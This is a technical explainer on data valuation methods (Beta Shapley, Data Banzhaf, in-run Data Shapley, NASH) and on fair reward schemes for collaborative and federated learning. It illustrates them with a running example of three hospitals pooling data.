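### What a ranking does not need

Values used only for ranking don't have to add up to a fixed total, as hospitals' shares of a payment do, because doubling every value leaves the order unchanged. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) therefore drops the requirement that values add up to the value of the full group.

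If the values don't have to sum to the total, the Shapley value is no longer the only suitable rule. Ghorbani and Zou wrote that uselessness, symmetry and additivity determine it up to a constant factor, but every semivalue has all three properties, including the leave-one-out value. Anyone who wants only a ranking can therefore choose the semivalue weights that work best.

Additivity is also easier to justify for payments than for rankings. If two customers use the joint model for different tasks and pay separately, a hospital will expect its total to equal the sum of its two shares. This reason doesn't apply to a ranking, but additivity still makes values easier to compute and interpret. Because accuracy is an average over test patients, additivity makes a training scan's value the average of its values for each patient. Those individual values help explain predictions by showing which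 training scans pushed the model towards or away from the correct answer for one patient.

### Changing the weights on small and large groups

Once a model has plenty of data, one more example hardly changes it. Kwon and Zou took datasets of 200 examples, gave 10% of them wrong labels, and measured how much each example added to groups of different sizes. In small groups, mislabelled examples clearly added less than correct ones. In groups of more than about 150, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Data Shapley nevertheless gives every group size the same total weight.

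Beta Shapley replaces these equal weights with a family of weights controlled by two numbers, α and β. The share of the weight that goes to joining a group of s others is

C(n − 1, s) × B(s + β, n − 1 − s + α) / B(α, β)

where C(n − 1, s) is the number of such groups and B is a standard function called the beta function. For the three hospitals, the weights and values are:

| Setting | Joining nobody | Joining one | Joining two | A | B | C |
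|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Beta(1, 1), which is Data Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 |

Kwon and Zou compared several settings on 15 datasets, using logistic regression, a classification model. When they flipped 10% of the labels and tried to find the flipped ones, the average F1-score was 0.458 for Beta(16, 1), which strongly favours small groups, 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. They also trained on a quarter of the data, choosing high-valued examples more often. Beta(16, 1) reached 75.7% accuracy, Data Shapley 74.9% and random selection 72.2%. Data Shapley did slightly better when they removed the worst examples from the full dataset one by one. Large groups matter more in that test, so the best weights depend on the task.

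Training a neural network adds another source of noise. It starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so the same data can get different scores. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) valued images five times with different random seeds and measured the rank correlation between the results, where 0 means no relation. The average was 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values, which weight every group of examples equally.

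They explain that noise does most damage where the weights are largest, so equal weights leave no group especially vulnerable. They define a safety margin as the smallest disturbance of the coalition values that can reverse the order of two points, when one point adds on average at least τ more than the other at every group size. The margin is τ for leave-one-out, less than (n − 1)τ for Shapley, and 2^(n/2 − 1) × τ for Banzhaf, the highest of any semivalue. With 20 points, the Banzhaf margin is 512τ, but the disturbance combines the noise in all 2^20 groups, so an error of τ/2 in each would be enough to reach it.

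A ranking can be stable and still be mediocre at finding mislabeled examples. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued 10% of examples. Flagging at random would give an F1-score of about 0.1. Data Banzhaf scored higher than Data Shapley on eight datasets, lower on four and the same on one. But its score was much lower on some, such as 0.36 against 0.57 on the Wind dataset, and its average over all 13 was slightly lower (0.33 against 0.35).

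### How to avoid training 2^n models

An exact calculation needs a trained model for each of the 2^n groups. The commonest remedy is to sample some of the orders in which the examples could join. Ghorbani and Zou's version works like this:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time. After each addition, train a new model and record how much the score changes.
3. When the score comes close to that of the full dataset, stop, and record zero for all remaining examples.
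4. Repeat with new orders. An example's estimated value is its average over the orders.

Stopping early is called truncation. In the order A, C, B, the hospitals' score reaches 10 after two steps, so there is no need to train on all three, and B gets zero. For real data, Ghorbani and Zou stop when the remaining gap is no larger than the uncertainty from a limited test set.

Sampling still takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives a worst-case formula for the number of orders needed: r² / (2ε²) × ln(2n/δ), where n is the number of examples, r is the range of the contributions, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted risk of exceeding it. With 1,000 examples, a range of 1, an error of 0.01 and a risk of 5%, this comes to about 53,000 orders, which means training 53 million models without truncation.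 An error of 0.01 would still be too large to be useful, because the 1,000 values add up to an accuracy of at most 1 and so average no more than 0.001. In practice, researchers stop sampling when the averages stabilize.

Banzhaf values take less computation to estimate. Wang and Jia form random groups, including each example with probability one half, and train a model on each group. They estimate an example's value as the average score of the models trained with it minus the average score of the models trained without it. Every model therefore helps estimate every example's value. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue allows this.

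**Nearest-neighbour models.** Another remedy is to choose a model simple enough for an exact formula. Jia and colleagues score a nearest-neighbour model by the share of the K training scans most similar to a test scan that have the correct label. Sort the n training scans from nearest to farthest, and let m_i be 1 if the label of scan i is correct for the test scan and 0 if it is not. The Shapley values then follow from the farthest scan inwards:

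s_n = m_n / n

s_i = s_(i+1) + (m_i − m_(i+1)) / K × min(K, i) / i

Suppose that K is 1, the test patient is ill, and there are four training scans:

| Training scan | Label | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Healthy | −2/3 |
| Second | Ill | 1/3 |
| Third | Ill | 1/3 |
| Farthest | Healthy | 0 |

The nearest scan turns a correct prediction into a wrong one whenever it is added after the second-nearest or third-nearest scan, which happens in two thirds of the orders. The values add up to zero because the model trained on all four scans makes the wrong prediction for this patient. With many test patients, each scan's values can be averaged across patients because of additivity.

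Most of the computation is sorting, and Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million examples. Valuing whole hospitals is harder, because when each party holds many examples, the time for an exact calculation grows with the number of parties to the power K, although it remains fast for K = 1. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, later changed how the model is scored, which improved the detection of wrong labels on most datasets. In both versions, the values describe a nearest-neighbour model, so a hospital that uses a neural network has to assume that the same scans matter to both models.

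**Valuation within one training run.** Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, value the data while the intended model trains. Training proceeds in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. For every example, the computer works out a gradient, which lists how fast the model's error on that example would rise as each parameter rises. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The move also changes the error on held-back validation examples, and a training example deserves credit to the extent that it lowers that error. Its credit for one step is approximately

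η × (g_val · g_z)

Here η is the step size, g_val and g_z are the gradients for the validation example and the training example, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has one parameter, η is 0.1, and the validation gradient is 2. A training example with a gradient of 3 gets a credit of 0.6, and one with a gradient of −1 gets −0.2. An example's value is the sum of its credits over the training run.

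In a small enough training step, the examples' effects add up, so each example's Shapley value is its own effect and no groups have to be compared. On GPT-2, an early language model, this approximation was generally within 10% of the true change in error. However, it gives two copies in the same batch full credit each. A more exact version lowers the credit for copies by including a term for interactions within the batch. The simple version takes about as long as ordinary training, and the more exact one about twice as long.

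These in-run values are narrower in scope than Data Shapley values. They apply to one training run and measure the effect of leaving an example out of single steps while the rest of the run stays the same. The validation data must also be available before training starts, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists among the method's key limitations.

### Does choosing high-valued data work?

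Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether Data Shapley selects better training data than chance, so Wang, Yang and colleagues tested it with logistic regression. They estimated the values from 40,000 coalition scores, selected the highest-valued examples, and compared them with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On clean data, the selection was about as good as an average random subset and much worse than the best one. After they flipped many of the labels, the selection matched or beat the best random subset.

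Their theory accounts for both results. If swapping a bad example for a good one never lowers the score, the Shapley value ranks every good example at least as high as every bad one. Choosing among good examples is harder because they can duplicate each other. The ranking is right for every budget if each example has a fixed weight and a group's score rises with its total weight, but the three hospitals do not fit this pattern. A alone is worth more than C alone, so A would need a larger weight than C, and so would B, which has the same data as A. A and B together would then have to be worth at least as much as A and C together, but A and B cover only six types, while A and C cover ten.

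Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the problem to adding up values across test examples. A scan that helps with rare tumours and one that helps with common tumours may have the same total value, and the highest-valued scans may all help with the same patients. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation example. It builds up the selection one training example at a time, always adding the one that most increases

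the sum over validation examples v of [1 − exp(−λ × S_v)]

where S_v is the total value of the selected data for v, and λ controls how quickly the benefit of further data levels off. (The 1 does not affect the choice.)

The hospitals show how this works if each patient type serves as a validation example. A and B each have a value of 1/2 for types 1 to 6, and C has a value of 1 for types 7 to 10. With λ = 2, the gains are:

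| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Second choice, after A | – | 1.4 | 3.5 |

The resulting order is A, C, B, which no semivalue could produce. This order depends on λ, and with λ = 1 the method would choose C first. Tian and colleagues report that their results on real data are not sensitive to λ.

The experiments tested NASH on three datasets with logistic regression and on three text tasks with fine-tuned (further trained) versions of the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B. NASH outperformed Data Shapley and random selection at every size tested. Data Shapley did better on some of the text tasks than on the other tasks. The quality of the examples varied more in those text tasks, and Data Shapley improved further when wrong labels were added. NASH needs no extra training runs, because anyone who measures accuracy already knows which validation examples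 each model got right. Once the values were available, selecting 10,000 of 20,000 examples took about 53 seconds.

### Results on language models

Wang, Mittal and colleagues applied in-run valuation to a GPT-2 model trained on about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a public collection of text that its makers had already filtered. About 16% of the training texts had negative values. When the researchers removed those texts and trained the model again, it reached a given test error in about 25% fewer steps. That figure excludes the first run, which was needed to compute the values, so the method saves computation overall only if someone trains on the cleaned data more than once.

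Wang, Mittal and colleagues also examined which training texts contribute to a prediction. They used GPT-4 to write new texts of varying similarity to a training text, then ranked the original among some 320,000 training texts by how much it contributed to predicting the new one. When the new text shared only a similar topic, the original's average rank was about 142 with the more exact in-run method. It was 292 with influence functions, which approximate leave-one-out values, and 20,917 with a measure of word overlap. The researchers argue that writers should therefore receive some compensation even when a model does not copy their words. A high rank is weak support for this, because the model might have learned just as much from another text on the same topic, and the in-run method accounts for overlap between texts only within a batch.

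The in-run formula assumes plain gradient steps, but most language models train with Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated Data Shapley values by retraining under each method and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of values. Random variation could explain this low correlation, since Wang and Jia found a correlation of 0.038 between runs of the same method. A more direct test compared predicted and actual changes in error within a single Adam run. The correlation was 0.84 for the original formula and above 0.99 for a version adapted to Adam. With a faster approximation of the adapted formula, GPT-2 trained at 95% of its normal speed.

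Ding and colleagues then valued 5,000 sentences from film reviews and retrained a small language model without some of them:

| Share removed | Lowest-valued removed | Random removal | Highest-valued removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% |

The order is the same in every row, which suggests that the values are informative. However, the gains over random removal are small, at about 15 of the 872 validation sentences in the first row and three in the second.

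These models are small by the standards of 2026. This version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. Tian and colleagues' largest model has 7 billion, which they say matches the largest scale in related work on making Data Shapley efficient. For larger models, some researchers avoid training altogether. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides valuation methods for language models into efficient approximations and substitutes that need no training. One proposed substitute is to ask a language model to judge the examples, as a quick alternative to values based on gradients.

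Paying for data imposes requirements that don't apply when data is only ranked. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a scheme for pricing language-model data, uses the Shapley value to divide money among contributors because the shares add up to the total. It keeps the number of parties low by valuing whole sources instead of single texts, and estimates their shares from 64 random orders, using a smaller model in place of the real one.

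## What changes when the reward is a model instead of money?

Money paid to one hospital can't also be paid to another. If the joint model of hospitals A, B and C earns 10, their Shapley values of 3, 3 and 4 use up the whole sum. A model, however, can easily be copied. The mediator could give every hospital the full model, worth 10 to each of them, and the rewards would add up to 30.

Sim, Zhang and colleagues built their reward scheme on this difference. They use no money because hospitals mainly want better predictions, there may be no revenue to share, and a party with useful data may be unable to pay to take part.

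Because a model can be copied, every party can receive the same one, but equal rewards can still be unfair. If everyone gets a model worth 10, C receives the same reward as B, whose scans only duplicate A's. To reward C more, the mediator has to give A and B worse models than it could have given them. Paying A less money would leave more for C, but giving A a worse model doesn't improve anyone else's. The only reason to give parties worse models is that they may otherwise contribute less or refuse to join.

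### Conditions for a reward that can be copied

Let r_i be the value of the model that party i receives, on the same scale as the coalition values, and let v_i be its solo value. Sim, Zhang and colleagues keep the four fairness conditions (uselessness, symmetry, strict desirability and strict monotonicity) and require that no reward be negative. They adapt the remaining conditions to models:

- **Feasibility.** No party gets a better model than the one trained on everybody's data: r_i ≤ v(N).
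- **Weak efficiency.** At least one party gets that best model: r_i = v(N) for some i. With money, the rewards would have to add up to v(N) instead.
- **Individual rationality.** Every party gets a model at least as good as its own: r_i ≥ v_i.
- **Stability.** No coalition can leave and make all its members better off. In every coalition S, some member already has a reward of at least v(S).
- **Group welfare.** The sum of the rewards should be as large as possible.

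When the reward is money, an allocation is stable only if every coalition's payments add up to at least what it could earn by leaving. For the three hospitals, the Shapley values don't meet this condition, because A and C get 7 between them and could earn 10 without B. When the reward is a model and C already has the best one, C has nothing to gain by leaving with A.

No rule can satisfy all these conditions when contributions differ. Group welfare is highest when everyone gets v(N), as in ordinary federated averaging, but equal rewards for unequal contributions violate fairness. The scheme therefore treats stability as optional and raises welfare only as far as the other conditions allow.

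### A rule with an adjustable exponent

Suppose two parties have solo values of 7 and 5, and their pooled data is worth 8. Party 1 adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. Party 2 adds 5 or 1, so its Shapley value is 3. The obvious way to turn these into model rewards is to multiply both by 8/5, which gives party 1 the full model, worth 8. Party 2 then gets a model worth 3 × 8/5 = 4.8, although it could train one worth 5 by itself.

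A party's reward can be worth less than its solo value whenever data has diminishing returns, as it does under information gain. The party's Shapley value is then never higher than its solo value, and scaling it up may not make up the difference. Party 2's Shapley value would have to grow by a factor of 5/3 to match its solo value, but the scaling factor is only 8/5.

Sim, Zhang and colleagues solve the problem by moving the rewards closer together without changing their order. They raise each Shapley value φ_i to a power ρ (rho) between 0 and 1 and multiply by a constant k, so that r_i = k × φ_i^ρ. The party with the highest Shapley value, φ_max, must get the full model, which fixes k at v(N) / φ_max^ρ. The rule is therefore

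r_i = (φ_i / φ_max)^ρ × v(N)

The fraction in brackets is at most 1, and a smaller exponent moves it towards 1. For party 2 to do at least as well as alone, 0.6^ρ × 8 must be at least 5, so 0.6^ρ must be at least 0.625. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log 0.6 is negative, gives

ρ ≤ log 0.625 / log 0.6 ≈ 0.92

With more parties, the mediator calculates log(v_i / v(N)) / log(φ_i / φ_max) for everyone below the top and uses the smallest result as the limit. For the three hospitals this limit is above 1, so every permitted ρ is individually rational:

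| ρ | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 8.66 | 8.66 | 10 | 27.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Hospital A would refuse to swap its own model for a payment of 3, but it has good reason to accept a model worth 7.5.

The fairness conditions hold for every ρ above 0, so the hospitals need some other basis for choosing a value. A and B will want a low ρ. C gets the full model at any ρ, and will want a high one if it competes with A and B. Sim, Zhang and colleagues suggest that parties may agree on a lower ρ when they don't yet know how their contributions will compare.

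Stability sets a separate limit. For each party i, the mediator checks that the reward r_i is at least the coalition value of the group of all parties whose Shapley values are no higher than φ_i. This takes one check per party instead of one per coalition. Hospital A passes because its group, A and B, is worth 6 and A gets at least 7.5.

As with money, even in a stable group, one member may gain if another is removed. If A and C worked without B, their Shapley values would be 6 and 4, and with ρ = 1 they would get models worth 10 and 6.67. A's model would therefore be worth 2.5 more than with B in the group, and C's would be worth 3.33 less.

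### Making a model of a chosen value

The mediator now has to produce a model worth exactly 7.5. It could train on part of the pooled data, but the number of possible subsets grows exponentially, and perhaps none of them has the right value. Sim, Zhang and colleagues add noise instead. Their method is for regression models, which predict a number, such as how far a patient's diabetes will progress. To make A's model, the mediator

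1. keeps A's own labels exact,
2. adds random noise with variance η to the labels from B and C,
3. trains a model on all the data, taking the added noise into account, and
4. adjusts η until the information gain equals A's reward.

Hospital A gets the full model if no noise is added to the other hospitals' labels. Infinite noise makes those labels worthless, so A gets the model it could have trained alone. Each model value in between can be reached with some noise level η. A's own labels stay exact, so A cannot improve the model afterwards by retraining it on its own data.

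A model with one parameter shows the calculation. Suppose the hospitals want to estimate the average change in a blood measurement. Their uncertainty about it beforehand has a variance of 1, and individual patients also vary around it with a variance of 1. The information gain from n patients is then ½ log₂(1 + n) bits. If A has 3 patients and the others have 12, A's solo value is 1 bit and the full model is worth 2. A noisy measurement counts for only 1/(1 + η) of a clean one, so a reward of 1.5 bits requires

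½ log₂(1 + 3 + 12/(1 + η)) = 1.5

The expression in brackets must equal 8, which gives η = 2.

This method requires everyone's data in one place and a separate training run for each party. Federated schemes that grade the models during training avoid the first requirement. All such schemes also depend on the parties not sharing the models they receive. If C gives its model to A, the grading has no effect, and only a contract can prevent such sharing.

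### How well the graded models predict

Sim, Zhang and colleagues first tested the rule on simulated data, with 250 points for each of three parties. Party 1's points covered the whole range of one input, while parties 2 and 3 each covered half. The Shapley values were 34.57, 29.24 and 30.78. Since these add up to v(N), the rewards at ρ = 1 are about 94.6, 80.0 and 84.2. Every party did better than it would have alone. But the data of parties 2 and 3 complemented each other so well that both could have got better models by leaving party 1 and working together. Lowering ρ removed this incentive, and the models of parties 2 and 3 also predicted better as their information gain rose.

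The tests on real data used records of 442 diabetes patients and a dataset of Californian house values. To create three parties, the researchers partly sorted the training data by one feature, such as age, and cut it into blocks of random size. The parties therefore had different amounts of data, some of it overlapping. The researchers did this 50 times for each dataset. They then compared each party's reward model with one trained only on that party's data, using the probability each model assigned to the correct answers on held-out data.

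Most parties got better predictions, but around 15% of the time the reward predicted worse than the party's own model. The comparison included only rewards that were individually rational in information gain, so by that measure none of these parties had lost anything. In some cases a party with a low Shapley value got a better predictor than the party with the highest value. Sim, Zhang and colleagues think chance may be responsible, but they also found that a poor choice of model weakens the link between information gain and accuracy. Losses occurred when even the full model offered little or no improvement, as it would for a large hospital that already predicts well. Such a hospital should ask for a guarantee measured by accuracy on its own patients.

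In a test with ten parties and 5,000 simulated points, the rewards at ρ = 0.5 differed in information gain, but most parties' models predicted almost as well as the best one because the task did not need all the data or exact labels. The researchers suggest a higher ρ for such cases.

### Other ways to grade the models

The exponent rule starts from Shapley values, which average absolute gains. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, average proportional gains instead:

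v(S ∪ {i}) / v(S) − 1

Each party's score is its relative gain, the increase in value divided by the value before it joined, averaged over the six joining orders. A party that joins first scores zero in that order, because dividing by the empty coalition's value of zero is undefined. C raises the value from 6 to 10 in four orders, so its score is 0.44. A and B each raise it from 4 to 10 in one order, so they each score 0.25. With the same exponent rule and ρ = 1, A and B get models worth 5.63, less than the 6 each reaches alone. To avoid this, ρ has to fall to about 0.89.

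The argument for ratios is that raising a model's accuracy from 10% to 20% may matter more than raising it from 90% to 92%. That may be true, but the ordinary Shapley value already gives more credit for the first improvement, since ten points are more than two, although the paper claims the opposite. The paper also uses a simulation with seven parties to argue that the ratio rule favors weak parties more, but its formulas do not support this. At ρ = 1, they give the weakest party about 13% of the value of the best model, compared with 22% under ordinary Shapley values. The ratio formula also fails when a party has no value alone. If the solo values are 5 and 0 and the joint value is 8, the party worth 5 gets nothing and the other gets the full model.

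More usefully, the paper shows that when every party has some value alone, a rule based on ratios can meet the same fairness conditions as one based on differences. The parties can therefore choose from an even wider range of rules than the semivalues.

*A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025), by the same researchers, obtains a single rule by also requiring that any two parties gain equally from each other's participation, a condition it calls balanced reciprocity. In the two-party example, party 1 gets the full model and gains 1 over its solo value. Party 2 must also gain 1, so its reward is 6.

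If only two of the three hospitals worked together, A and C would get rewards of 10 and 8, a gain of 4 each, and so would B and C. A and B would get 6 each. When all three work together, C's presence adds r_A − 6 to A's reward, and A's presence adds r_C − 8 to C's. These amounts must be equal, so C gets 2 more than A. C receives the best model, with a reward of 10, so A and B get 8 each.

Filter and colleagues prove that no other rule combines balanced reciprocity with weak efficiency, if parties outside a coalition keep their solo values. Under this rule, the parties don't have to negotiate an exponent, and none ends up worse off than alone as long as extra data never lowers a coalition's value. However, the rule satisfies only a weaker form of strict desirability and strict monotonicity, so two parties that differ only in what they can do alone may get the same reward. That is a fault only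 if a hospital should get extra credit for data that is no more useful to its partners than another party's.

### Combining models with payments

Grading seems wasteful when a party would gladly pay for the better model. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, let every party have the full model and settle the differences in money. A party's net payment is

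p_i = n × φ_i − v(N)

and a negative number means that the party pays. One can think of each hospital as first paying 10 for the model, like a customer with no data. The pool of 30 then goes back to the hospitals in proportion to their Shapley values, so A and B get 9 each and C gets 12. In the end, A and B each pay 1 and C receives 2. Each hospital also has a model worth 10, so all three are better off than alone.

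A party pays if its Shapley value is below the average. The payments add up to zero, so the scheme suits a group that does not sell its model. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this is the only formula with these four properties: payments balance, equally useful parties pay the same, payments are additive, and a party that contributes nothing pays the model's full value. However, the formula adds money to model quality, so the hospitals must first agree on a single price for a given gain in accuracy, even if one of them has far more patients who would benefit.

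To deal with parties that cannot pay, the researchers work out who owes what to whom. Party i owes party j the average amount that j adds over all orders in which i comes first. For the hospitals:

| | Owes A | Owes B | Owes C | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | – | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

A hospital without cash can spend only what it earns from the others. Hospital A earns 3 from C and owes 4 for the full improvement, so it gets three quarters of the improvement and a model worth 6 + 3 = 9. The same is true of B. C earns 3 from each of them, which is enough to pay for everything it receives. If A can then pay the remaining 1 in cash, it gets the full model and C keeps the money.

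In general, a linear programme finds the largest share of the improvement that each party can afford. The mediator then continues training each party's own model on the pooled data until its accuracy on a shared validation set reaches the required level.

The rules differ considerably in how much they give to the parties below the top:

| Rule | Two parties | Hospitals A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7, 5 | 6, 6, 4 |
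| Ratio-based, ρ = 1 | 8, 1.9 | 5.63, 5.63, 10 |
| Shapley-based, ρ = 1 | 8, 4.8 | 7.5, 7.5, 10 |
| Shapley-based, ρ = 0.5 | 8, 6.2 | 8.66, 8.66, 10 |
| Balanced reciprocity | 8, 6 | 8, 8, 10 |
| Payment scheme, nobody has cash | 8, 6 | 9, 9, 10 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested their scheme on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Five parties held images of different digits: only 0; 1 and 2; 0 to 3; 3 to 5; and 6 to 9. With unlimited budgets, the party with 6 to 9 received the most money because it had four digits that nobody else had. With no money, only that party got the full model, but the others still got better models than their own.

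The party with only zeros had little to trade, so without money it was entitled to a model about 9 percentage points more accurate than its own. With a budget of 0.3 (on a scale where perfect accuracy is worth 1), the improvement grew to about 40 points. Its spending also helped the others, since the parties with intermediate datasets used their extra income to buy more from the party with digits 6 to 9. Under this scheme, a weak contributor's money improves everyone else's reward, whereas the exponent rule doesn't take money into account.

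### Synthetic data and predictions as rewards

A finished model limits what its owner can do. A hospital that receives a tumour detector cannot use it to study another disease, or retrain it later with a better method. *Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards* (Tay, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes rewarding parties with synthetic data. A mediator pools the real data, trains a generator to produce similar examples, and gives each party some of them. The party adds these to its own data and trains any model it chooses.

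To value a dataset without reference to any task, the researchers measure how closely it resembles all the available data, real and synthetic, with some credit for size. Each party keeps its own data, so its reward cannot fall below its solo value:

r_i = max{v_i, (φ_i / φ_max)^ρ × v*}

where v* is the highest reward on offer. It can exceed v(N), because the synthetic examples may add something to the pooled data.

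Setting a floor at each party's solo value guarantees individual rationality but doesn't make the reward attractive. In the two-party example, with ρ = 1 and v* = 8, the floor raises party 2's reward from 4.8 to 5, which is the value of its own data, so it gets no synthetic examples. The floor can also violate strict desirability, because two parties with the same solo value may both end up at the floor even though one is more useful to the group. Tay and colleagues avoid needing a floor by choosing ρ and v* together so that the exponent rule alone gives everyone at least their solo value. The mediator then adds synthetic examples to each party's data until the combined dataset reaches its target value, favouring examples that raise the value most.

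In experiments with five parties, each party trained a classifier on its real and synthetic data. If the rewards work as intended, parties with higher Shapley values should get more accurate classifiers. The correlations were positive but varied widely:

| Dataset | Each party mainly has its own classes | Two parties have all classes, three have only some |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card transactions | 0.523 | 0.791 |
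| MNIST digits | 0.459 | 0.338 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.174 | 0.835 |

With five parties, a correlation of 0.174 is hard to distinguish from zero. Tay and colleagues take the results as confirmation that performance matches contribution, but that seems too strong for individual hospitals. The method controls how closely a party's data resembles the whole, which is only loosely related to accuracy on a particular task.

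Parties can also collaborate without sharing data or parameters. In *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each party runs its private model on a public set of unlabelled examples and sends only the predictions to a host. The host combines them into a weighted average, which is usually better than any one party's predictions. A party's contribution is the average weight its predictions receive. Its reward is a share of the combined predictions, which it uses as labels to train its own model further.

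Suppose the public set has 1,000 scans and the average weights are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. C gets the combined predictions for all 1,000 scans, and A and B get them for 750 each. A party can also pay for more predictions. If the full set of predictions is worth 1 and A pays 0.1, A gets predictions for another 0.1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.143 of the set, or 143 scans. B and C split the 0.1 in a ratio of 3 to 4.

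The scheme needs no Shapley calculation because the weights add up. For the same reason, its fairness depends on how the host sets them. If A and B have nearly identical models and the host weights each by its accuracy, both get full credit for what they duplicate. Hu and colleagues prove a limit on how much a party's error can rise. They report that in practice no party did worse than before, but their extended abstract gives no figures.

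### What working consortia give their members

No working federation is publicly known to have graded its members' models by contribution in 2025 or 2026. The clearest evidence comes from drug companies, which have the strongest reasons to do so because they compete directly. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structure, on their confidential data in under ten weeks, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Apheris, which runs the network they used, says in *FEDERATED NETWORK* that members choose which projects to join and that those who take part "receive the resulting model". Its brief description of the terms mentions no adjustment for the amount or quality of their data.

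If every participant gets the full model and everyone else gets nothing, the reward has only two levels. This rule is easy to write into a contract and doesn't require valuing anyone's data, but it gives a company little reason to contribute more than the minimum for entry. Most contracts between companies are private, so some may set more than two levels.

Health care projects focus on whether a federation is worthwhile. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) describes a platform on which hospitals train or test shared chest X-ray models, and argues that the proper comparison is with what one institution can do alone, which is the test of individual rationality. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports on a system installed at five institutions in several countries.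 In a simulated federation, most but not all centres did better than they did by training alone. Training across the real institutions was still awaiting approval from the bodies that govern their data.

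## How can federated training give better models to those who contribute more?

A federation that wants to grade its rewards has to do so during training. Handing out weaker copies of the model at the end doesn't work, because federated averaging gives every party the current model at the start of each round. By the last round, even a hospital that contributes nothing has an almost finished model, as Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*.

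This means that in every round the server must also score each party's update (the changes that the party's training made to the parameters) without seeing the data behind it. The server must then send each party something whose quality depends on that party's score.

### Scoring an update by its effect on accuracy

The most direct test is to apply an update and see how well the resulting model performs. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, give the server a validation set for this purpose. When parties upload complete updates, a round works like this:

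1. The server applies each party's update to its copy of that party's model and measures accuracy on the validation set.
2. It divides each accuracy by the sum of all of them to get x_i, and computes sinh(5x_i). The function sinh grows faster and faster, so it widens the gaps between parties.
3. It averages the result equally with the party's previous reputation and rescales all reputations to add up to 1. A party that falls below a threshold is expelled.
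4. It combines the updates and sends each party only the largest entries of the combined update. The number of entries depends on the party's reputation and on the size of its dataset, each relative to the highest in the group.

Suppose three updates give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 50%. In that round, the second party's score is 79% of the first's, and the third party's is only 37%, although its accuracy is 56% of the first's. If the second party also has half as much data as the largest party, it gets about 39% of the entries. (The server has to take the dataset sizes on trust.)

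The server tests each party's model separately, so this score resembles a solo value. It gives hospitals A and B each full credit for the six patient types they share.

Shapley values would take the overlap into account, but training a separate federated model for every coalition takes too much computation. The server can instead reuse the updates it already has. To see what A and C would achieve together in this round, it applies only their two updates to the current model. Suppose accuracy is 70% before the round, 74% with A's update, 73% with C's and 76% with both. A adds 4 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value for the round is 3.5. C's is 2.5. The server then adds up each party's values over the rounds.

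*Redefining Contributions* (Tastan, Fares and colleagues) traces this approach to a "contribution index" that Song and colleagues proposed in 2019. One version of the index computes the values once, and another computes them over many rounds. The paper also describes later, faster methods. Wang, Rausch and colleagues estimated the values in 2020 by sampling and by testing groups of parties. Liu and colleagues skipped rounds in which the model had little left to gain.

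Like in-run data values, these measures describe effects within a single training run, so they don't show what the final model would have been if a party had never joined.

### Scoring an update by its direction

Accuracy tests need a validation set, and hospitals may disagree about which patients belong in it. A cheaper method compares the updates with one another. The cosine similarity of two updates u and v is

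cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The similarity is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a model with many parameters, a list of random numbers is almost at right angles to any useful update.

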